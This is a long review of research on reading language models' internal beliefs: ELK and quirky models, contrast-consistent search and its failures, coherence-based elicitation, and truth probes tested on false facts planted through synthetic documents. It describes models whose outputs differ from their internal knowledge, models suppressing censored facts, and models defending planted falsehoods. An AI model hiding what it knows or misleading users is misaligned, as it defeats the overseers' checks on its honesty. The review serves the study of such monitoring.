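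People's concepts can also be faulty. The report describes people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and who question an AI system that knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues think the system ought to say yes, because something real causes the pattern of illness that these people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, it ought to say no. So a reporter that translates well could leave a false theory of disease uncorrected. The researchers restricted themselves to "narrow" elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. They did not count cases like the miasma example for or against a strategy.

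### Quirky models

The vault is a thought experiment, but Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in real language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which gave 96 quirky models. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a specific systematic error when it contains Bob. For instance, when the prompt contains Bob, the models trained on addition accept a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high, and the models trained on city locations place a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

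In the most demanding test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions, using the correct answers as labels, and applied them to Bob's hardest questions. This resembles the vault, where people can check the easy cases but need the truth in hard cases where the output is misleading. It also reproduces the ambiguity between the two reporters. When Alice is in the prompt, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn to read either one.

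To measure success, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the lost accuracy a probe recovers:

share recovered = (A_probe − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

Each A is an AUROC for telling true claims from false ones. The floor is the AUROC of a probe that reads Bob's answers from Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe that reads the correct answers from Alice's prompts. On the hardest questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the difference. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best probe recovered 89% of the difference.

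Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. On hard questions, the recovered share ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for judging whether a review was positive, excluding two datasets where the floor and ceiling were nearly equal. The share was higher for more capable models. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for beliefs without labels, recovered 54% on average.

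This is good evidence that a model's activations can carry the right answer while it outputs a wrong one. However, the researchers had trained the same models to give right answers, so they already had strong reason to think the knowledge was there, and they had also tied every error to a single name.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's answers without working out the correct ones. They modelled the normal range of activity on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such a detector could succeed just by detecting the absence of the name Alice. They spread each behaviour over 16 names and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training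 examples. This usually made detection harder, in many cases much harder. Their best method averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked on all models and tasks.

Even a reliable detector of this kind would probably not help much with sincere errors. Bob's mistakes come from an unusual rule that the model applies only in some prompts, but an assistant that learned something false about a medicine and reasons from it normally may show no unusual activity.

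### Later work

Researchers have since studied models that conceal something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, but the researchers recovered it both from the model's output alone and by reading its internal computation.

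Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for knowledge that no researcher had planted. Models from Chinese developers often give false answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers used a language model to generate questions on such subjects and kept 90 that tended to draw inaccurate answers. They then compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a fact as revealed if the responses stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. One Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts, and 73% after the researchers trained it to be honest about unrelated matters. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the model. None of the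 techniques they tested eliminated false answers.

Other work tries to train something like a reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a second persona, trained inside the model, that reports what the model knows, replacing a separate program that interprets its activations. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to distinguish true answers from those that satisfy a particular judge. The model checked users' one-digit sums and was partly rewarded for agreeing even when the sum was wrong. Each prompt described how suggestible the judge was. The researchers then asked the model to answer for a judge who was not suggestible at all, a case it had never seen in training. It accepted 21.6% of the wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a version trained without the descriptions. However, the 21.6% is an average over nine training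 runs, and the method failed in three of them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved away from most of the strategies in its 2021 report. For a time it mainly hoped to detect when a familiar result comes about in an abnormal way, for instance when the camera shows a diamond for some reason other than a diamond in the room. In 2025 it turned to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running the network on random inputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). Its researchers try to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. They have a method that does this for simple networks, averaged over random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's account from 2026, describes the detection of abnormal mechanisms as "mostly on the back burner" and adds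 that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

If the new approach works, it might show in advance that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### What a perfect reporter would do with a sincere error

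If someone solved the problem and built a reliable direct translator, then by the 2021 report's standard it would never give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. It could meet this standard even if the model were often wrong. If a thief's tampering fools the predictor as well as the owners, the predictor falsely believes that the diamond is in the vault. The direct translator will accurately report that belief, and someone would still have to find out that it is false.

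The quirky models give a rough idea of how much error could remain. Even with Alice in the prompt, the ceiling on the hardest questions was an AUROC of 0.87. A method that recovered all of the lost accuracy would still rank a false claim above a true one about one time in eight. Some of that error may come from the probe, but some probably comes from gaps in the models' knowledge.

A perfect reporter would still reveal whether a model that gives a wrong answer knows the right one. This matters in practice because a developer can try to change what the model reports if it has the knowledge, but the model needs better information if it doesn't. Today's methods can often show that a model has the knowledge, but they can't show that it lacks it. The retrained Qwen3 model may not have known the remaining 27% of the facts, or it may still have been suppressing them. Casademunt and colleagues could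 not tell whether this model did worse than a larger one because of stronger censorship or weaker general ability.

The lie is the simplest case in the medicines example. The assistant says the combination is safe, the reporter says the assistant expects internal bleeding, and the contradiction exposes the lie.

If the assistant has no settled belief, the 2021 standard doesn't favour either answer, because the assistant doesn't know that one is worse. A useful reporter would give a probability, as one could calculate from a Bayes net, or indicate that the assistant has no stable estimate. Either response would at least warn the patient not to rely on the answer.

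A perfect reporter adds little in the case of the evaluative error, because the assistant has no reason to hide the bleeding. It misjudges how bad the bleeding is. Christiano and colleagues consider "How good are the consequences?" well outside the scope of narrow elicitation. They would have people ask about the facts and judge the near-term consequences themselves, leaving harder questions to their future selves, who may understand more. This helps a patient who regards internal bleeding as harmful, but not someone who shares the assistant's mistaken judgment. According to the 2026 account of the Center's research, the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what an AI system should be aligned to.

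Whether a perfect reporter would reveal the factual error depends on what the assistant knows outside the conversation. An assistant might tell patients that the two medicines are safe to combine, yet correctly predict that someone who took both will bleed when it continues a hospital record. Christiano and colleagues treat correct predictions of an event's observable effects as strong evidence that a model knows about the event. In this case, a perfect reporter should reveal the danger, which a lie detector might miss.

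But if the false belief affects everything the assistant does, the reporter will answer that the medicines do not cause bleeding, which matches what the assistant told the patient. The people training the reporter may also miss the mistake. If the pharmacists who label its training cases have read the same outdated text as the assistant, the direct translator and the human simulator will both answer that the combination is safe.

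## Finding beliefs without labels

A probe trained on labels from pharmacists who share the assistant's mistake would reproduce that mistake, which is one reason to look for a model's beliefs without human labels. People also can't label questions they can't answer, and such questions will become more common as models become more capable. Even with correct labels, a probe might work like the human simulator and read the model's representation of expert opinion instead of the model's own belief.

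### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search. A model that believes a claim should disbelieve its negation, and Burns and colleagues expected few features of a model's activations other than belief to follow this rule. The method therefore searches the activations for a feature that does. This doesn't require knowing which claims are true.

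The researchers start with a list of yes-or-no questions and answer each one both ways. For "Are cats mammals?", x+ is the question followed by "Yes" and x− is the question followed by "No". They run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.

The most obvious difference between the two versions is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which has nothing to do with truth. A step called normalisation removes this difference by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and doing the same for the "No" versions. What remains should include the difference between a true answer and a false one.

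A probe of the same form as the linear lie probe then converts the activations of each version into a number p between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the version is true. Instead of fitting the probe to labels, the researchers adjust its weights to minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + [min(p(x+), p(x−))]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term measures confidence and is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. To answer a new question, the researchers average p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and count anything above 0.5 as a yes.

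Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions, from the sentiment of film reviews to common-sense reasoning. It was right 71.2% of the time on average, leaving out one model that had already been trained on most of the questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A probe trained without labels on one task usually worked on others too, which suggests it detected something fairly general.

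They also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had a large effect on only one model. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed at about 83%. The model seems to have known answers that it did not report. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate the errors.

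### A false belief scores as well as a true one

Suppose the question is whether the two medicines are safe together, and the assistant firmly and wrongly believes that they are. A probe that detects this belief might give p(x+) = 0.95 and p(x−) = 0.05. The consistency term is [0.95 − (1 − 0.05)]² = 0, and the confidence term is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the loss is 0.0025. The probabilities and the loss would be the same if the medicines really were safe.

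| What the probe reads | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm belief in a true claim | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Firm belief in a false claim | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Firm disbelief in a claim | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| No leaning either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Belief in a claim and its negation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |

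The method therefore rewards consistency and cannot register error. Nothing in the formula depends on what the medicines do.

The loss is also unchanged if "true" and "false" are swapped, so it doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe in both directions and reported the higher accuracy. This is harmless if the model is mostly right, but if an assistant were wrong about 80 drug combinations out of 100, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score 20% in the correct direction and 80% in the reverse. Reporting the higher score would reverse all of the assistant's beliefs and make it look well informed. The researchers describe a way to choose the direction without labels, using claims joined by "and", which are true only if both parts are. One could also choose it using a few claims that nobody doubts.

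Harmful beliefs raise the same problem. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied contrast-consistent search to pairs such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". One of their measures, the contradiction index, estimates how far a model accepts both statements or rejects both:

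index = p(safe, yes) · p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) · p(harmful, no)

In simulated scores, a model that consistently believes the safe statement gets an index of 0.17, one that consistently believes the harmful statement gets 0.20, and one that accepts both gets 0.74. The index can therefore reveal a model that is confused about a stereotype, but not one that firmly believes it. To find that model, someone has to check which statement it accepts and already know which one is harmful.

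### The principal-component variant

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that does not use the loss. For each pair, they subtract the normalised activations of the "No" version from those of the "Yes" version. They then find the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most, and classify each claim by whether its difference falls above or below zero along that direction. This was right 70.1% of the time, about one percentage point less than contrast-consistent search. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the pairing and the normalisation, and little from the loss.

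The mathematics helps to explain why. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) consider any direction in the activations and let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" versions along it. Normalisation makes the averages of X and Y zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when both versions lie far from the centre, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when they lie on opposite sides, which corresponds to consistency. So a direction with high variance will tend to have a low loss, and both methods favour whatever feature produces the largest differences within pairs. If that feature is truth, they find truth.

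### What else satisfies the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe trained this way could learn any yes-or-no property of the questions. Take any property h that each question either has (h = 1) or lacks (h = 0), such as containing an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

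Their second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. One can reverse any probe's answers to any set of questions by replacing p with 1 − p for both versions of each question. This doesn't change the total loss if the loss is slightly corrected to treat yes and no symmetrically. Any pattern of answers can therefore achieve the same loss as the original.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that any of them is linear or that training would find them. The feature that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues saw no principled reason why this feature should be knowledge, so they tested what training does find, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

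In the first experiment, researchers added an irrelevant word, "Banana" or "Shed", at random to the end of prompts about whether a film review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The principal-component method sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Contrast-consistent search sorted them perfectly by that word in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

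Farquhar and colleagues next tested a more realistic distraction, an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and after each review it stated, at random, that Alice thought it was positive or negative. The probes trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but gave almost no information about whether the review itself was positive. A probe trained with labels still predicted the review's sentiment well, so the model's activations contained that information. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes trained without labels may have detected only whether the answer at the end of the prompt repeated the word attributed to Alice, rather than her opinion as such.

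In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a passage, and Alice never stated an opinion on that passage. In the examples, she always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. When the researchers gave the model a new passage about a company, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, while the other methods mostly gave the correct one. This result seems less secure than the others, since Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

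Even ordinary changes in prompt wording affected the results. On TruthfulQA, the methods did better when the prompt began by instructing a "Professor Smith" to take each question literally and avoid common myths. This should have made no difference if the probes were detecting the model's knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist even if future methods use more of the logic of belief than the rule about negation. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs are also consistent, so extra logical conditions would not exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many such belief-like features, whereas Burns had suggested there would be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own belief.

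In the medicines example, the patient has read an old leaflet and thinks the combination is safe. A probe that returns "safe" may have found the assistant's belief, or only the assistant's representation of the patient's belief.

### Removing the distractions

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two versions of each claim. This cancels whatever differs between the versions, including which one is true, and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana". They then used a clustering algorithm to group claims with similar averages, and normalised each group separately. With "Banana" claims in one group and "Shed" claims in another, the word no longer distinguishes claims within a group.

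On film reviews with random words added, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the model Mistral 7B from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of the principal-component method from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94. The improvement is large, but the researchers had added the distracting words themselves, and they say their method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

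Instructions about how to answer can also interfere with a probe. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, gave models the same item to judge under different instructions, such as to answer "Yes" or "No" or to choose between "A" and "B". The item stays the same, so any consistent change in the activations should come from the instruction. These changes lay mostly along a few directions, typically about eight. The researchers trained a linear probe to tell safe responses from unsafe ones when the model was asked whether a response was safe, then removed those directions from the probe. When they negated the question, the original probe's AUROC was 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. With the directions removed, it was 0.891.

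Finding these directions takes no labels, but training the probe does. Researchers can instead train the probe on the model's own answers to the ordinary question. Jang and colleagues found that a probe trained this way recovered the model's assessment even when a negated question led the model to give the opposite answer. This comes closer to measuring what the model believes, as long as the model answers the ordinary question honestly. If the model sincerely judges a dangerous response to be safe, the probe should output "safe".

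### Internal coherence maximisation

A more ambitious method uses the model's predictions in place of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of unlabelled claims and look for the labels that fit together best according to the model. They call this internal coherence maximisation. It gives each possible set of labels D a score:

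U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

Here yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same addition problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the search could raise the score by giving every claim the same label.

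Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so there are four consistent ways to label the claims. A model with an ordinary understanding of "harmless" can predict the claim favouring honesty from the one favouring correct code, and vice versa, so marking both as true scores highest.

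There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight claims labelled at random and adds or revises one label at a time. At each step, it picks the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. It then resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers can then train the model on the finished labels.

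On TruthfulQA, the method reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct answers and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. The researchers found this suspiciously good, so they ran the search again on a file without labels to make sure that none had leaked in. The method failed completely on a task they had designed to be impossible, where the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have arrived at that rule from its own idea of a good poem. They conclude that the method only works for concepts already "salient" to the model.

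*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that a family of coherence-based methods, including this one, succeeds when the model's initial expectations are already a good approximation of how the data arise.

The method could plausibly correct an isolated mistake. If the assistant knows that both medicines thin the blood, and correctly judges most other pairs of blood thinners to be unsafe, those labels would make "unsafe" more likely for this pair too. But if it believes that blood thinners in general are safe to combine, the wrong labels would predict each other, and the search would return the whole set with a high score.

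The same applies to values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied the method to everyday moral judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The method agreed with human labels at least 81% of the time in all four models tested. It did much worse on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, where one small model's accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%. These figures measure agreement with crowdworkers, who in one of the two main datasets came mostly from English-speaking countries. When the crowdworkers are mistaken about what is harmful, a model that shares their mistake is scored as correct and a model that is right is scored as wrong.

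### Three harder tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests made these methods look better than they are. In the usual datasets, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false claims are about equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets without each of these properties and tested contrast-consistent search, the principal-component method and several ways of prompting. One of these, bootstrapped prompting, repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. It is a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that takes less compute. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared simple methods of this kind with the full search in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Canavan and colleagues also tested probes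 trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that they would work on harder tasks.

**Prominent features other than truth.** The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

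They then used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods tracked political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except a combination of many principal components still tracked political leaning more closely than correctness. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

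These results matter more than the banana experiment because nobody deliberately added the distraction. A monitor that used such a probe to detect false political beliefs might instead be sorting statements by party.

**Uneven training data.** If nearly all the claims in a training set are true, nearly every "Yes" version is true and nearly every "No" version is false. Subtracting each group's average would then remove much of the difference between truth and falsehood, along with the difference between the two words. A monitor would face this problem with a capable model, because most of the model's beliefs are correct.

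The researchers tested it on sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method recognised the malicious ones with an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model. On the mathematics problems, the two label-free probes did worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. To the researchers' surprise, the probes did as well as usual, or better, when all the training solutions were wrong.

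**Questions without a factual answer.** The last dataset mixes solutions to mathematics problems with normative political claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The researchers had another model rewrite the political claims to leave out anything one could check. A good method should give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to wrong ones, and scores in between to the political claims. To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in the scores comes from the mathematics:

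relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the scores on mathematics and P for the scores on political claims, and each μ is an average. The result is close to 1 if the political claims all get scores near the middle, and 0.5 if the method scores both kinds of claim the same way.

Some methods ranked correct solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC of over 0.8, but no method without labels for this task reached 60% relative confidence. Their confidence was about as high when they classified political claims as "true" or "false" as when they classified arithmetic. Bootstrapped prompting did well on mathematics but was overconfident about politics, while contrast-consistent search partly just separated the two kinds of text. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for every political claim, did much better, so the activations contain the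 distinction. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial.

This result is relevant to the evaluative error. "The combination causes internal bleeding" is a factual claim, while "bleeding of this kind is not bad enough to matter" is at least partly a value judgment. If a probe gives the second claim a score of 0.95, we cannot tell from the score whether the model treats the claim as a fact, holds it as a value, or has no real view.

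The researchers tried two remedies. The first combined up to 256 probes, weighting them by how well they agreed with one another or by how well they did on the easy task. The second trained a single probe on the label-free loss and the easy labelled cases together. These remedies sometimes did better than the other methods, as the combination of principal components did on the PolitiFact statements, but neither was reliable across the three challenges. The researchers also tried cluster normalisation on the problems with a professor's opinion, but it did not improve the results appreciably.

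### What a reading without labels is worth

A label-free probe that worked as intended would show that the assistant believes the two medicines are safe together. The pharmacists' opinions would not have influenced this result, so if they disagreed with the assistant's belief, that would be a reason to check the clinical evidence, though it would not show who was wrong. If the pharmacists shared the assistant's mistake, comparing their opinions with the probe's result would give no reason to check.

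When such a probe fails, it tracks whatever stands out most in the activations, such as the patient's opinion or the reassuring tone of the leaflet. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to check the results against. One partial safeguard is to add an irrelevant opinion to the prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and distrust the probe if its output changes.

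Nearly all of these experiments score the probe against the correct answers, so it is hard to tell how often it reads the model's beliefs rather than something else. If the model believes something false and the probe reports that belief accurately, that counts as an error. A fair test would need a model whose false beliefs the researchers know in advance.

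## Truth probes tested on planted false facts

Researchers can plant a false belief in a model to test whether a supervised truth probe, trained on statements labelled true or false, tracks what the model believes.

### What the labels teach

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, mostly by filling in sentences from tables. For example, they made a false version of "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" by taking the number from another row. They trained a small neural network on the language model's activations on statements from five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth. It was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. When they asked one of these models directly whether statements were true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, it was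 right only about 54% of the time.

Azaria and Mitchell also suggested that a model keeps track of truth because this helps it predict text. A text that says the sun orbits the Earth is likely to then call this an old misconception, while one that says the Earth orbits the sun may move on to other planets. To see how this tracking could develop, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model quickly memorised individual facts, and only much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in its activations. If large models work in the same way, they classify a statement by comparing it with what they have memorised, so they should classify a falsehood as true if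 they have memorised it as fact.

The first probes had an obvious weakness, which was that they failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, therefore used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with their negations or opposites. Their preferred probe takes the difference between two averages, like the cruder of the linear lie probes:

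θ = μ_true − μ_false

Each μ is the average activation for statements with that label. In the two larger models tested, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The probes were not simply measuring how likely a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", for instance, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though that completion makes the sentence false.

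Marks and Tegmark then checked whether the models use this direction. They added θ to the activations of false statements and asked the model to label them "TRUE" or "FALSE". If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect is

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled the false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. In Llama 2 13B, a direction learned from statements about cities had an effect of 0.85 on statements about Spanish words. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the model's own judgment.

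The labels in both studies record what is true. But the researchers chose facts that the models were likely to know, so the true statements were mostly the ones the models believed, and a probe could have learned to detect either truth or belief. A probe only has access to the model's activations, so it could track truth only indirectly, by reading something that usually agrees with the truth better than the model's present belief does, such as knowledge left over from earlier training. Azaria and Mitchell describe their probe as extracting what the model "believes". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, with simple and uncontroversial statements, they can't distinguish truth from related properties such as being "commonly believed".

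If researchers convince a model that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the real figure is about 350°F (177°C), the two readings give opposite results.

| What the probe learned to read | "Paris is in France" | "Cakes bake at 450°F" | "Cakes bake at 350°F" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's present belief | True | True | False |
| Knowledge left from earlier training | True | False | True |

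This doesn't settle whether the probe tracks common opinion. If the model is trained on documents in which all professional bakers recommend 450°F, its estimate of common opinion may change along with its own belief.

### Planting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran this test with 24 false facts, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four classes by how plausible a model would find them.

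| Class | Number of facts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | Assad's government in Syria crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

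They tried three ways of planting each fact. The simplest was a prompt, the most effective of 20 persuasive ones written by another model. The second, mechanistic editing, changes the weights that connect a subject to one of its attributes, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F.

The third was fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and had a language model produce 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles and textbooks. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Opening every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false weakened belief in the egregious facts but made little or no difference to the others.

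### How deeply the model believes it

A model that repeats the cake claim when asked about cakes may have learned only to repeat it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth", or how closely a planted fact resembles one the model learned in ordinary training. They checked whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact the same way they represent real knowledge.

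For the first of these, they asked the model that believed cakes bake at 450°F to write smart-oven software and a web page with a cake recipe. They also asked it about temperature safety in commercial bakeries and had it roughly estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. None of these requests mentioned the planted temperature. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the real one, and the researchers excluded unclear cases. Across all the facts, edited models mostly did not apply what they had learned. Models that had learned from documents or a prompt often did, though less often in practical tasks when the fact was egregious.

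When challenged, models that had learned a planted fact from training documents held to it more firmly than models given it in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its developers had just trained it on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. A model whose prompt said that the Kansas amendment had passed then replied that voters had defeated it. The model trained on documents making the same claim still answered that it had passed. The researchers also had a second model argue against the planted fact for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept to their claim, and some tried to persuade their opponent.

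Egregious facts did worse here too. One model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Egregious facts also did poorly when researchers showed models full descriptions of the real and invented worlds and asked which was more likely. But Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, could keep the cake belief even after a good deal of reflection. It noted that 350°F is common advice and still concluded that 450°F was best. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on average across six facts, including this one.

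In the comparison most relevant to harmful errors, the researchers put models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. A model instructed to pretend that the planted fact was true often stopped pretending. For subtle facts and for events before the cutoff, the models trained on documents were much more likely to give the false answer anyway. A model with a sincere error would do the same, since it doesn't know that its answer is dangerous.

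These tests are also the only evidence that the planting worked. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers have to check a planted belief in much the same way as any other, so the model may still be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. The gravity example shows that the second can happen.

### What a standard probe reads

To test the activations, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a name belongs to a company or an artist. The statements were labeled truthfully and were unrelated to the planted facts. They then applied the probes to multiple-choice questions about each planted fact, once with the false answer filled in and once with the real one. They counted a question as showing the planted belief only if the probe got both versions wrong. In the cake example, the probe would have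 to score 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

The probes mostly classified false facts planted through documents as true, except for the most egregious ones. Although the probes were trained on labels of what was actually true, they tracked what the model now believed. If the model still knew the real facts, these probes did not detect that knowledge.

The same thing happened with the prompted models, however, and those models often abandoned the claim under pressure. A standard probe therefore doesn't distinguish a lasting belief from a claim that the model accepts for the length of a conversation. Instructing the models to answer from first principles helped separate the two, since it lowered the probe's readings more for prompted models than for those trained on documents. The results were less clear on ordinary chat answers than on multiple-choice questions. On chat answers, the probes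 often favoured the false fact even in the original model, before it was planted, so they probably hadn't carried over well to that format.

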